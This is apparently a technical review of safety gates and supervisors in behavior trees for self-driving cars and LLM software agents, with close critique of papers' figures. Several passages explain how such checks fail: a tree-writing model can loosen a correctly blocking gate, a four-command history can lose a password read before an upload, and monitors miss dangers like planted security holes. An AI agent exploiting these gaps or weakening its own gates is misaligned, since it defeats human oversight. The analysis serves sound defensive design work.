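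Under ISO 26262, the carmaker lists the hazards that a malfunction could cause and rates each one in each operating scenario. The automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) runs from A to D, with D the most dangerous. It depends on how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in that scenario, and how well people could avoid the harm. The carmaker then chooses a safe state for each combination of hazard and scenario, such as a more cautious driving mode or an immediate stop.

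Engineers also draw a fault tree for each hazard, which works backward from the hazard to the faults that could cause it. An AND gate in this diagram means that the hazard needs all the listed faults, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. (These are logic gates, not safety gates.) Conejo and colleagues turn each AND gate into a sequence, each OR gate into a fallback, and each fault into a condition that tests whether the fault is present. The safe state becomes an action that follows the hazard check. In simplified form, with an invented pair of faults to illustrate the AND gate, the result looks like this:

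```
Fallback
    Sequence
        Fallback                               (OR gate)
            Speed too high?
            Car off its planned path?
            Sequence                           (AND gate)
                Satellite position lost?
                Position on the map lost?
        Brake to a stop                        (safe state)
    Sequence
        Other hazard?
        Its safe state
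```

In this tree, Success means that a fault is present. If the car is off its planned path, the inner fallback returns Success and the sequence goes on to brake. On a drive with no faults, every condition returns Failure, so the root also returns Failure and the supervisor does nothing.

A program called ft2bt does the conversion automatically from a diagram of the fault tree and a table of the hazards. It produces only the structure, so someone who knows the car still has to write each action and each condition, for example by deciding how far the car may stray from its path.

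### Which hazard comes first

The order of the hazards in the fallback determines which one the supervisor deals with. Conejo and colleagues put the hazard with the highest ASIL on the left and break ties by putting the more likely hazard first. Their example has two hazards, both caused by faults in the software that steers the car and controls its speed. The second is a failure to follow the speed limit or the planned path. Its rating changes with the scenario, and the order changes with it:

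| Scenario | First hazard | Second hazard | Hazard checked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | B | The first |
| 2 | C | C | The more likely one |
| 3 | C | D | The second |

Scenario 3 is a one-lane road in heavy traffic and bad weather, with pedestrians trying to cross. The safe state for the second hazard also differs in each scenario, and in scenario 3 it is emergency braking. Another layer of the tree therefore has to identify the scenario before the tree checks for hazards. If that layer misidentifies scenario 3 as scenario 1, the supervisor may detect the fault correctly but respond too mildly.

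Within each hazard, the tree orders the faults by probability. The most likely fault comes first in a fallback, which stops at the first Success, and the least likely comes first in a sequence, which stops at the first Failure. This saves very little computation. The most likely fault in the example has a probability of 0.002, so putting it first lets the tree skip the remaining checks only once in 500 times. The ordering does make the response slightly faster when a fault occurs. Average detection times ranged from 0.098 s for the speed check to 0.147 s for the slowest check, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 cm in the extra 0.049 s.

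### Detecting danger instead of granting permission

Unlike a safety gate, which allows an action only when its conditions hold, the supervisor lets the car do anything until a condition detects danger. With perfect information the two are logically equivalent, since "neither too fast nor off the path" is true exactly when "too fast or off the path" is false.

The supervisor and a gate differ when information is missing. If the program that measures the car's position crashes, the supervisor's condition "Car off its planned path?" may return Failure because it has found no deviation, and the car drives on. A gate that requires positive evidence that the car is on its path would block the action. An engineer can fix the supervisor by adding "position data missing" to the fault tree, but must remember to do this for every sensor.

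The supervisor also acts later than a gate can, because its condition detects a problem only once the car is off its path. A gate on a lane change could block the maneuver before it starts, but it wouldn't help if the steering failed on a straight road, where the car has no decision to make. The supervisor and the gate complement each other, as Nav2's collision monitor complements the checks inside a robot's tree.

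Like that monitor, the supervisor doesn't depend on how the driving software works. It needs only the software's inputs and outputs, so engineers can update the navigation algorithms without redesigning the supervisor. But if they change the car's sensors or actuators, they have to redesign the supervisor's conditions and actions.

*Using Behavior Trees in Risk Assessment* (2025) starts from a table of the ways each part of a robot's mission can fail and copies the results into the mission tree. There, BehaviorTree.CPP lets an engineer specify what should happen if an action such as "Pick" fails. This keeps the safety information with the action, as a gate does, but a fault in the mission tree can disable both the action and its safety handling.

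### Tests in the Renault

Conejo and colleagues tested the supervisor in simulation and then in the Mégane at Renault's facilities in Spain. The speed check initially raised many false alarms in normal driving. It compared the car's speed with both the road's limit and the speed requested by the navigation software. When that software lowered the requested speed before a sharp curve or an obstacle, the check immediately flagged the car as too fast, even though it was already slowing down.

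They addressed this by adjusting how long a deviation must last before it counts as a fault, and they suggest a speed tolerance where necessary. For example, if the requested speed drops from 14 to 8 m/s and the car brakes comfortably at 2 m/s², it will be above the requested speed for 3 s. A supervisor that waits 3 s before raising an alarm will ignore this harmless case, but a car that keeps speeding at 14 m/s will travel 42 m before the supervisor reacts. A better check would compare the car's speed with the speed it should have at each moment while braking, which would need only a short wait.

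The team then deliberately caused faults, one at a time in 47 trials and several at once in 33. The supervisor identified the right fault in 94% of cases on average, ranging from 86% to 100% across the seven faults. Only one fault went unnoticed, in 6% of cases. In the other errors, the supervisor reported the wrong fault, which does no harm if the reported and real faults lead to the same safe state. Detections that took longer than 0.5 s counted as misses, so the average detection times may leave out the slowest cases.

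False alarms occurred in 2% of normal driving cases. That rate is probably acceptable in a research car but not in a product, because a driver who had a needless emergency stop once every 50 trips would soon switch the system off.

In one trial of scenario 3, a constant steering command pushed the car off its path. The supervisor applied the emergency brake, and the car stopped 1.07 s after the fault was detected (the same paper also gives 1.25 s). Even braking hard at 8 m/s², a car can stop in 1.07 s only from about 31 km/h or less. From 72 km/h it would need at least 2.5 s and 25 m. Most of the stopping time depends on the brakes and the speed, so this result is weak evidence about the tree. Detecting the fault took longer than the usual 0.1 s because the car first had to drift beyond the permitted distance.

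#### One fault at a time

The supervisor can identify only one fault at a time, because its fallbacks stop at the first Success. Ordering the faults by severity means the supervisor usually responds to the most dangerous hazard, but two faults together can make the planned response unsafe. For example, the planned response to a camera failure might be to pull over, which the car cannot do if the steering has also failed. A parallel node could test for all the faults on every tick, and the tree could then choose a response that works with the remaining equipment.

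The architecture's structure ensures that a detected hazard leads to the planned response. Conejo and colleagues write that the architecture "inherently guarantees" functional safety because it is derived from the safety analysis, but safety also depends on whether the analysis lists every hazard, the conditions detect those hazards, and the planned responses are safe.

Emergency braking in scenario 3 protects pedestrians in front of the car, but a driver following closely on a wet road may not be able to stop. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), on remotely driven cars, warns that stopping alone does not necessarily reduce the risk to an acceptable level. To minimize risk, the car has to take its surroundings into account. The scenario check in the Renault's tree does this only coarsely. In *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe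 Stop Supervisor* (2019), Krook, Svensson and colleagues applied formal verification to a supervisor designed to stop an automated vehicle safely.

### A new branch for a blocked road

The Renault supervisor can respond only to hazards that someone has analyzed. Goba, Gado and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Pavement*, use language models to write a new branch when a car meets a situation that its tree doesn't cover. They connected Nav2 to CARLA, a driving simulator, and gave the car one of Nav2's ready-made trees. If the root of that tree returns Failure, three programs, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, take over in turn:

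- The Descriptor receives an image from the front camera, describes the scene and decides whether it is critical.
- The Planner writes a list of steps in plain English.
- The Generator turns each step into a subtree, using only actions that the navigation software already offers.

In the one driving scenario that Goba and colleagues describe, a fire truck blocks the car's lane. With the original tree, the car stops behind the truck, and after a few seconds the tree fails. The language models then wrote a turning maneuver, and the car got around the truck and reached its goal. The part of the recovery that they added is roughly:

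```
Sequence
    Back up 5 m at up to 5 m/s
    Turn
```

The reversing action replaced one that made the car wait. It moves the car back 5 m at 5 m/s (18 km/h), which takes about a second. No condition precedes it, so the tree itself does not check for a cyclist behind the car. The models had planned the maneuver from a single forward-facing image. An obvious addition would be a gate that requires clear space behind the car. The gate would need a rear-facing sensor.

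The method also needed more human help than the abstract's phrase "no human intervention" suggests. Before the car uses a subtree, a human expert reviews it and repairs it if it is malformed. Goba and colleagues had to adjust the turn angle before the maneuver worked. If a generated tree fails, the system prompts a human operator to intervene.

Generating a tree took 21.4 s on average over 1,000 scenes. That is tolerable for a car already stopped in a safe place, the only situation where the method should run. The Descriptor took nearly half of that time and was poor at judging whether a scene is critical. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.5 over 6,000 scenes. A program that always answered 0.5 would do at least as well, since its error could never exceed 0.5. Goba and colleagues play down the problem because the models run only after the original tree has failed. But the Descriptor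 can still end the process by classifying a blocked road as uncritical, which would leave the car where it is.

### DS-GBT: gates written by a language model

Chian and Zhai designed DS-GBT to add safety gates to behavior trees that a language model writes. One of its three parts, a parser, reads safety requirements in plain language, such as "do not exceed speed limits in residential areas", and turns them into rules for the gates. The parser also produces a risk map, which labels situations such as a crowded street with the dangers to expect there.

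The second part, the generator, writes a behavior tree for the current task. It puts gates at points where an action could affect safety, such as setting off or changing speed, and assigns the parser's relevant rules to each gate. It also uses the risk map to favor safer plans, such as a slower route through a crowded area.

The third part runs the tree and checks the gate before each action. If the gate fails, there are three possible responses:

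| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| A fixed fallback | Slow down, or keep doing what the car was doing |
| A recovery subtree | Return to a safe place |
| Regeneration | Ask the generator for a new tree |

The choice depends on the "severity and context" of the failure, but Chian and Zhai give no rule for making it. It matters because either option can be dangerous. Regeneration is too slow when a pedestrian has just stepped off the curb. If the gate failed because the car is approaching an obstacle, keeping the current state would let the car continue toward it.

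While an action runs, the third part also compares the car's behavior with the plan and with physical limits, such as maximum acceleration. If it detects a deviation, it sends the generator a report with the type of problem, the car's state, and the expected and actual actions.

A parser's mistake in a rule affects every gate that uses that rule. "Maintain minimum distance from obstacles" doesn't specify a distance, so the parser has to supply one. If it uses the same distance for every speed, a fast car can crash even when the gate works as designed. The generator can also leave out a relevant rule. The check before each action would not detect either mistake, because it only tests whether the gate's own rules are true.

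### Results in the simulated city

Chian and Zhai tested DS-GBT in their own city simulator, with traffic, roadworks and pedestrians who appear suddenly. In each of 200 scenarios, the agent had to deliver a package while obeying the traffic rules. They compared DS-GBT with four alternatives: a language model alone, a language model with a second model that checks its decisions, a fixed gated tree built from logs, and an ungated tree that a language model rewrites.

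| Method | Tasks completed | Violation rate | Model calls per task | Average time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 32.8% | 6.2% | 15.3 | 250 ms |
| With a second model as guard | 69.5% | 1.7% | 22.1 | 480 ms |
| Fixed gated tree | 73.2% | 0.9% | 10.5 | 80 ms |
| Changing tree without gates | 67.1% | 2.3% | 18.7 | 320 ms |
| DS-GBT | 75.8% | 0.4% | 16.8 | 180 ms |

DS-GBT had the highest completion rate and the lowest violation rate. Its advantage over the fixed tree grew in harder conditions, with more traffic, more sudden obstacles and noisier sensors. DS-GBT completed 77.5% of tasks at the lowest of three difficulty levels and 69.5% at the highest, while the fixed tree fell from 76.1% to 55.3%. This widening gap is the paper's strongest argument for rewriting the tree during a task. Violation rates rose roughly fourfold for both, from 0.3% to 1.1% for DS-GBT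 and from 0.8% to 3.2% for the fixed tree.

Ten experts also watched recordings from 20 scenarios and rated how safe each system seemed. DS-GBT scored 4.6 out of 5, and the fixed tree scored 3.8.

#### What the percentages count

A violation rate of 0.4% in 200 scenarios is 0.8 of a scenario, and 75.8% is 151.6 scenarios, so these percentages cannot come from running each scenario once. Five runs per scenario, or 1,000 runs in total, would give whole numbers, but Chian and Zhai don't mention repeated runs or give error bars.

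The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the number of runs. With 1,000 independent runs each, four DS-GBT runs and nine fixed-tree runs would have a violation. If the two were equally safe, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 27% of the time. With 200 runs each, the two would differ by about one run with a violation.

Chian and Zhai define the rate as the "percentage of times an agent violates predefined safety rules", which could mean the share of decisions rather than runs. If each task involved 100 decisions and each had an independent 0.4% chance of a violation, about a third of the tasks would include at least one.

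#### Removing the gates

To measure what each part contributes, Chian and Zhai switched parts off one at a time:

| Version | Tasks completed | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full DS-GBT | 75.8% | 0.4% |
| Without gates | 68.2% | 2.1% |
| Without the risk map in planning | 72.5% | 1.2% |
| With gates that nothing checks before an action | 73.1% | 1.5% |

The drop in violations from 2.1% to 0.4% is the most direct evidence that the gates work, because the rest of the system stayed the same. A drop of this size would be very unlikely to occur by chance in 1,000 independent runs per version, but it easily could in 200, where it would mean roughly four violations against one.

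Some of the other differences are hard to explain. Unchecked gates cannot block an action, yet the version with them had fewer violations than the version without gates. Perhaps a model that has to write down safety rules also plans more carefully. The gates also raised the completion rate by 7.6 percentage points, even though blocking an action usually makes a task harder to finish. If the violation rate is the share of runs with a violation, avoided violations can account for at most 1.7 of those points.

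Training may also have favored DS-GBT in the comparison with the fixed tree. In a separate test, DS-GBT's completion rate rose from 71.0% to 75.9% as it learned from its mistakes over five rounds of 100 scenarios. Its 75.8% in the main comparison is close to that final rate, so it may come from a trained version. If so, the untrained version would have done slightly worse than the fixed tree's 73.2%, at least on scenarios of similar difficulty.

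Other researchers would find the results hard to reproduce. Chian and Zhai don't name the language model, and several of their references are wrong. The entry for *From Prompts to Pavement*, for instance, gives a different paper, on tuning language models for several tasks. Chian and Zhai based the changing tree without gates in their comparison on *From Prompts to Pavement*, by Goba and colleagues, but the two differ considerably. Goba and colleagues' system generates a tree only after the original one has failed and takes 21 s, whereas the version in the comparison took 320 ms per decision.

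#### The average time per decision

To set the threshold for an obstacle check, an engineer would have to allow for the distance a car travels in the longest time between two gate checks. Chian and Zhai don't report this time. They report average decision times of 180 ms for DS-GBT and 480 ms for the version with a guard model, in which a car at 10 m/s travels 1.8 m and 4.8 m. Because DS-GBT regenerates its tree only occasionally, some decisions could take much longer than average. For example, the average would be about 180 ms if 98% of decisions took 80 ms and the other 2% took about 5 s, enough time for the car to travel 50 m.

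### Gates that the generator can loosen

In DS-GBT, the language model that writes the tree may also change the conditions in existing gates. This makes sense for a gate that blocks too much, such as one that requires 13 m of free space even at walking pace.

However, the system cannot reliably distinguish a gate that is too strict from one that is correctly blocking unsafe actions. Suppose a van blocks the lane, and the only way around it is too close to a row of cyclists. The gate correctly refuses the maneuver every time. DS-GBT treats repeated refusals without a way out as a "decision deadlock" and reports them to the generator as a problem to solve. The generator could solve it by waiting or finding another street, but also by reducing the distance the gate requires.

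The violation rate fell from 0.7% to 0.3% during training, which is some evidence that the changes didn't make the gates worse in these scenarios. But each round had 100 scenarios, so both rates amount to less than one run per round. A dangerous change might also cause no violation until a rare situation came up.

Li and colleagues avoid this problem by banning changes that weaken gates. DS-GBT could adopt a similar rule by keeping the parser's output in a global gate that the generator cannot edit. The generator could still make individual gates stricter, but a person would have to approve any change that loosens a gate.

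### Checks on driving commands without a tree

Other recent projects check a car's decisions before it acts but don't use a behavior tree. In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model ranks pairs of actions, such as braking while staying in the lane, from best to worst. The safety check uses reachability analysis, which calculates the states that vehicles could reach in the near future. The ranked list resembles the children of a fallback, and a program could take the first pair that passes the check. The important difference from DS-GBT is that the language model has no control over the check.

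*Causal Scene Narration* (2026) uses a check with the same form as a gate, in which two rules must both hold. The driving model's predicted path must agree with the navigation command, so that the car doesn't turn left when the command is to turn right, and the car must keep making progress. If either rule fails, a simpler and more cautious controller takes over. An ordinary distance check would miss a wrong turn that doesn't bring the car close to anything.

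Staying in the left lane may be safe but make a car miss its exit. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a system that predicts a command's consequences and rejects the command if it would be unsafe or prevent the car from completing its mission. In simulations with deliberately faulty commands, conventional safety checks did not detect those that were safe but would prevent the mission. In a behavior tree, safety and mission completion would be separate checks, a safety gate and a task precondition. Merging them makes a safety refusal look like any other failure.

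*ADRD* (2025) also has a language model write the driving rules, but as a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of questions and has no Running status. The system automatically tests and revises the tree in a highway simulator. Separating rule-writing from driving leaves time to test a new rule before a car depends on it.

### Behavior trees in driving software

*Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles Using a Hierarchical Behavior-Based Arbitration Scheme* (2020) reported that most advanced self-driving platforms used finite state machines to choose maneuvers. Some projects have since used ordinary behavior trees. WATonomous, a student team at the University of Waterloo, uses BehaviorTree.CPP to make driving decisions for its car, Eve. The tree handles reaching the destination, following lanes and crossing intersections. The team was still updating its code in August 2026.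 Testers also use trees to control the other cars in a simulation. In GeoScenario's *Behavior Layer*, a user supplies a tree for each simulated vehicle that selects maneuvers such as driving or stopping.

Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system, adopted a behavior tree but later moved away from it. An early version of its *behavior path planner* used a tree to choose which maneuver to activate, because the developers expected the number of maneuvers to grow and wanted the code to stay maintainable. In 2023 the Japanese company TIER IV proposed a replacement in Autoware's *[Proposal] New architecture for behavior path planner module*. The tree ran only one maneuver at a time. If a car was steering around a parked vehicle and also had to change lanes to reach its destination, the lane change had to wait, sometimes until very little road was left.

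Behavior trees are good at choosing between actions, but driving often requires combining them. TIER IV's design passes the path from one maneuver to the next, so a lane change can begin partway along a path around a parked car. One developer asked whether a behavior tree could achieve the same result if its actions returned Running and worked in the background, as they do in Nav2. That would stop one maneuver from blocking the other, but the car would still have two paths when it can follow only one.

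The replacement still has something like a gate. Each maneuver first proposes a change to the path, and the car follows the new path only after approval, which can come from a human operator. If an approved maneuver later turns out to be unsafe and its path changes sharply, the manager removes it and every maneuver built on it. A behavior tree has no equivalent of this, because its nodes don't record which decisions depended on which. Autoware currently also keeps validation in a component separate from the planning modules.

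#### Production cars

No public documentation appears to describe a production car that uses a gated behavior tree. The Renault was a test vehicle, and Scania chose behavior trees for a driverless truck project rather than for trucks on sale. *TreeIRL* (2025) reports tests of self-driving cars on public roads in Las Vegas, but the "tree" in its name refers to a search through possible future maneuvers, not a behavior tree.

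Companies seldom publish enough for outsiders to know how their software makes decisions. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, by König, Heinzemann and colleagues, describes a highway planner that Bosch and Volkswagen's software company Cariad were developing for production cars. The planner is written in C++, and its full code is confidential. The team automatically translated the code into a model for nuXmv, the model checker that BehaVerify also uses, and combined it with a simulated three-lane highway. Other cars could brake at up to 8 m/s², accelerate, or break off a lane change halfway, as long as the planner's car could still avoid a collision by staying in its lane and braking immediately. The model checker found two safety-relevant faults in versions still under development.

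## Gated trees built from the logs of software agents

A software agent is a language model that issues commands, such as editing a file, running a test or opening a web page. If it works in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer, the sandbox can log every command and replay it later without harming anything. Li and colleagues use such logs to build a tree that guides the agent and gates that restrict it. When they measured the two separately, they found that the tree produced most of the increase in the agent's success, while the gates produced most of the drop in safety violations.

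### From a log to a tree of steps

The logs come from OpenHands, an open-source platform for software agents. A program uses fixed rules to cut each log into steps, called macros, that contain one or more commands. A new macro starts when something observable changes, such as when the agent moves to another directory, starts the tests, or switches from editing files to browsing the web. A language model then writes a short description of each macro, such as "run the failing test". The system uses these descriptions to find matching steps, but never to judge safety.

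Successful runs become paths in the tree. The program merges a new macro with an existing one at the same point if they use the same kinds of tools and resources and have similar usage statistics and descriptions. But it never merges a macro into one that has its own gate, because the gate may not suit the new step.

The top of the tree has 21 branches for different kinds of task, such as editing code or filling in forms. At each point in a new task, the agent's model proposes its next step in a few words, and the software scores how similar the proposal is to each available macro:

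| Best similarity score | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.78 or more | The agent takes the matching macro |
| 0.70 to 0.78 | The agent takes it, and the software saves the match for later inspection |
| Below 0.70 | The tree stops steering, and the agent explores on its own for a while |

To choose between macros, the software adds half of each macro's past success rate in similar situations to its similarity score. For example, it chooses a macro with a similarity of 0.76 and a 90% success rate, which scores 1.21, over one with a similarity of 0.80 and a 40% success rate, which scores 1.00.

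The model then carries out only the chosen macro. It receives the task, the path through the tree so far and a short summary of the local details, rather than the full transcript.

### What a gate reads

Before each risky command, the software fills in a record for the gates:

| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Command | Its type, tool and arguments |
| Files | Full paths, the working directory and the permitted workspace |
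| Network target | Domain, address, port and protocol |
| Program | What the command starts, and which program started it |
| Data | Length, type and a digital fingerprint |
| History | The last four risky commands in the same macro |

The information comes from the sandbox rather than from the model's summary of its work, so a misleading summary cannot change it. The history lets a gate detect a dangerous combination of actions, such as reading a password file, packing it into an archive and sending it to a website.

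The history holds only the last four commands, so if the agent reads the password file and then writes four harmless files, the read is no longer in the history. The history also covers only the current macro, and switching from file commands to a browser normally starts a new one. A gate on the upload may therefore have no record of the read, and would then have to block the upload because of its destination.

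Many gates are short, deterministic code. Such code is poor at judging what a text means, so for commands that carry data, some gates call Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier. It receives the record and up to 1,000 characters of the data, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". Li and colleagues call these gates deterministic too, because they fix the model and remove randomness from its output. The classifier can still be wrong, and the dangerous part of a long file may lie outside the excerpt.

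### How an unsafe deletion becomes a gate

Global gates apply from the start. When a command passes them but the sandbox's safety monitor flags it, the software uses the log to write a new gate.

Suppose an agent fixes a bug in an online shop's code in `/workspace/shop` and then cleans up. Command 41 of 60 deletes `/workspace/shop/data`, which the monitor protects. The global gates allow the deletion because the directory is inside the permitted workspace and no gate lists it as protected.

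The software replays parts of the run to find the command where the violation first appears. It can halve the range each time, so 60 commands need about six replays. It then removes commands from both ends of the stretch while the violation still occurs. Here, the violation occurs when the sandbox is restored to its state just before command 41 and that command is run alone, so the shortest violating stretch is one command. The stretch has to be continuous, so for a leaked password it would include the read, the upload and everything between them.

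Command 41 belongs to the macro "Clean up generated files", so that macro gets a local gate. A language model receives the record of the unsafe deletion along with records of safe ones, and writes a short Python function to tell them apart. The software accepts the function only if it blocks every unsafe record and at most 2% of the safe ones (1% for a global gate).

With 200 safe deletions on record, a local gate may block four of them and a global gate two. Three possible rules would fare as follows:

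| Rule | Safe deletions blocked | As a local gate | As a global gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never delete anything | 200 | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delete only inside folders named `build`, `tmp` or `cache` | 3 | Accepted | Rejected |
| Never delete `/workspace/shop/data` | 0 | Accepted | Accepted |

The last rule does best on the test but protects only one directory in one project. The test can detect overly broad gates, but it can detect overly narrow ones only if the logs contain other unsafe deletions.

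Suppose the software adopts the rule about folder names. In a later project, the agent tries to delete `/workspace/blog/data` while cleaning up. The command passes the global gates but fails the local gate, and it must pass both, so it doesn't run. The model receives the gate's message and proposes something else. But if the agent tries the same deletion during a macro called "Edit the source code", this local gate doesn't apply and the deletion goes ahead. Whether a local gate applies therefore depends on how the software has classified the agent's current step.

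### Updating a gate

The same limits on false blocks apply when the software revises a gate. A revision could pass if it also permits deletions inside folders named `dist`, but not if it permits deleting the shop's `data` directory, because that deletion is recorded as unsafe.

The test covers only recorded cases. Despite the ban on weakening gates, a new version could therefore allow a deletion that the old one blocked if no log contains that deletion. Li and colleagues checked 18,400 recorded unsafe cases and found that none had become permitted again. This confirms that the software applies the rule to recorded cases, but it doesn't measure how the gates handle dangers missing from the logs.

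The limit on false blocks applies to each gate separately, and false blocks add up across gates. The sample of safe cases also has to include the commands the agent will need.

Rules written by language models often need this kind of testing. *NOMOS* used a model to extract rules from the written policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop. One rule blocked every tool, including the tools for checking identity, until the customer had proved their identity, so no conversation could get past the first step. Of 79 candidate rules for the airline, 10 survived automatic checks. In a separate test that removed the checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules could not work at all. A sample of safe cases would expose the identity rule immediately, because the rule would block every identity check in the sample.

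### Recovery as a shortest path

An agent blocked by a gate may keep trying the same action. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, which tested gates without a behavior tree, an agent failed one airline task in all five attempts because it never found a permitted alternative. Li and colleagues treat a run as stalled if gates block the same kind of risky command three times within five steps, if three macros in a row change nothing, or if the agent proposes an equivalent macro twice without progress.

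The tree then takes over the choice of steps. The software looks up successful runs of similar tasks that ended in a similar environment, and searches for the cheapest path from the current node to one of those endings. Each step costs

```
cost = 1 + 0.5 × risk level
```

Suppose one route takes two steps at risk level 3 and another takes four steps at level 0. The short route has a total weight of 2 × 2.5 = 5 and the long one has a total of 4, so the agent takes the long one because its total is lower. If the safe route took six steps, its total would be 6 and the agent would take the risky one. The formula penalizes risky steps but doesn't rule them out, so the gates still have to check every command along the way. The search skips steps whose preconditions don't hold and considers paths of up to eight steps. If it finds no path, the run ends. Since a tree has only one path to each ending,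 the search is in effect choosing which past successful run to follow.

Recovery raised the number of solved tasks from 351 to 368 out of 500. With recovery on, 67 tasks stalled and 42 of them ended in success. Since the total rose by only 17, many of the 42 would probably have succeeded without recovery. Removing the risk term reduced the number of solved tasks to 360 and lengthened the average recovery from 3.1 to 3.7 steps. The longer recoveries are odd, because a search without the risk term looks only for the path with the fewest steps, but different tasks may have stalled in the two versions. The comparison doesn't include violations, so there is no direct evidence that the risk term makes recoveries safer.

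### Results on 500 software tasks

The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. The agent has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. The model was GPT-4o. The tree came from logs of six other sets of tasks, so the agent could not follow a recorded solution.

After building the first tree, Li and colleagues used its failures on those other tasks to improve it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model from Google, looked for the earliest step where a different choice might have prevented the failure, and the software added a step from a similar successful run. The software kept the change only if the success rate on old tasks fell by no more than two percentage points.

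| Version | Tasks solved | Tasks with violations | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 173 (34.6%) | 14 | 208,000 |
| With global gates | 194 (38.8%) | 4 | 196,000 |
| With the first tree | 251 (50.2%) | 2 | 148,000 |
| With the improved tree | 368 (73.6%) | 1 | 126,000 |

Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and they determine most of its cost. Both versions of the tree include the global and local gates.

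#### What the gates added and what the tree added

Another version used the improved tree without local gates. It solved 360 tasks and had violations in two, which makes it possible to divide up the total gain:

| Addition | Extra tasks solved | Fewer tasks with violations |
|---|---|---|
| Global gates | 21 | 10 |
| Improved tree | 166 | 2 |
| Local gates | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 195 | 13 |

The tree accounts for 85% of the extra successes, and the global gates account for 10 of the 13 avoided violations. These shares might differ if the parts were added in another order, but the overall pattern is clear and also appears on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on websites. There the global gates reduced the number of tasks with violations from 28 to 7, while the number solved fell only from 160 to 157. The full system solved 543.

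The violation counts are small. If the global gates had no effect, a split as uneven as 14 to 4 would still occur about 3% of the time, assuming independent tasks. The fall from 4 to 1 could easily be chance. The change from 2 to 1 provides no evidence about local gates, because three violations cannot be split more evenly. Even with the website tasks, the totals are only five without local gates and three with them.

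The evidence that the tree itself improves safety is a little better. Across SWE-bench Verified, WebArena and 448 science questions, the number of tasks with violations fell from 49 with the agent alone to 13 with global gates and 4 with the full system. If the tree made no difference, a split as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about 5% of the time. The improvement may be because the guided agent attempts fewer risky commands, 4.9 per software task compared with 6.2 with global gates alone.

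Besides choosing steps, the tree supplies the path that the model reads in place of the transcript. When Li and colleagues gave the model the transcript instead, it solved 303 software tasks rather than 368, even with room for 32,000 tokens. Some of the improvement may also come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which repaired the first tree to produce the improved one. Li and colleagues didn't test how many tasks Gemini would have solved as the agent.

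#### When gates do raise success

Gates can contribute more to success on other kinds of task. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, four gates without a tree raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini from 29.6% to 42.0% on 50 airline customer-service tasks. With new random seeds and three times as many runs, the rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. In these tasks, a forbidden cancellation leaves the wrong data in the airline's records, so the task fails, and blocking the cancellation gives the agent another chance. In a programming task, a stray write outside the workspace rarely determines whether the repaired code passes its tests.

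Almost all of the improvement came from a gate on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it blocked something. The gate on baggage changes was right only 2 times out of 42. In a simulated shop whose tools already refused forbidden changes, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8% when gates were added, though this could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues don't report how often their gates were right, but many of the blocked commands may have been harmless. The global gates blocked an average of 0.7 commands per software task, or about 350 over 500 tasks, yet only 14 tasks had violations when run without gates. Repeated attempts at the same thing probably account for part of this gap, and the researchers' way of counting violations may have missed some.

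### What counts as a violation

The researchers ran every task three times and counted a violation only if it occurred in at least two of the runs. This hides occasional violations, so the share of runs that broke a rule may be higher than the reported rates. If each run independently had a 10% chance of a violation, 2.8% of tasks would have one in two or more runs, which is the rate reported for the agent alone. By the same calculation, the 0.2% reported for the full system could correspond to violations in 2.6% of runs. The true figures are probably lower than 10% and 2.6%, because repeated runs of the same task tend to go the same way.

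A violation also has to trigger one of the sandbox's monitors, which detect actions such as writing outside the workspace, deleting protected directories or contacting forbidden websites. An agent that adds a security hole to the shop's payment code may trigger none of them.

The gates have this blind spot too, because the software writes them from cases that the monitors flagged. The test therefore measures how well the gates reproduce the monitors' results before a command runs, and it cannot reveal a danger that both miss.

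### Tasks the tree doesn't cover

A task counts as covered if the software can confidently assign it to one of the 21 branches, the task stays in that branch, and every step matches a macro. Of the 500 software tasks, 430 were covered. The agent solved 345 of these with the tree and 171 with only the global gates. It solved 23 of the other 70 either way.

Li and colleagues claim protection only from the global gates on uncovered tasks, which made up 22% of the website tasks. An agent therefore has the fewest safeguards when it does something unfamiliar, which is also when its designers are least likely to have anticipated what could go wrong. Loosening the match between proposals and macros would cover more tasks, but more steps would then run under gates written for something else.

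New tools cause a related problem because the gates' records describe only files, programs and network connections. An engineer has to add any other kind of information before a gate can use it. In customer-service tests, *LEANGUARD* (2026) found 338 calls that changed data without the customer's confirmation and 268 that acted on something the customer didn't own. A gate with only the file and network fields could not detect either mistake.

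### An old model and a worn-out test

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may gain less from a tree because they plan better on their own. The tree also helped smaller models. When it was built from some of the SWE-bench tasks and tested on the rest, Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, solved 14.0% of the test tasks without the tree and 58.8% with it. GPT-4o solved 34.2% without the tree. There appears to be no published test of the method with a leading model from 2026.

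Gates may remain useful for longer than guidance. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, the much stronger GPT-5.2 still proposed forbidden changes, and gates raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%. Nobody has repeated that test. *LEANGUARD* found that larger models broke company policy less often than the smallest ones but were more vulnerable on another benchmark, where direct attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time against a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 74.4% of the time against one with 9 billion.

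SWE-bench Verified has also lost its value as a test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI reached this conclusion in February 2026 because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. These flaws affect the absolute scores more than the comparison between runs with and without the tree, since the same model attempted the same tasks in both.

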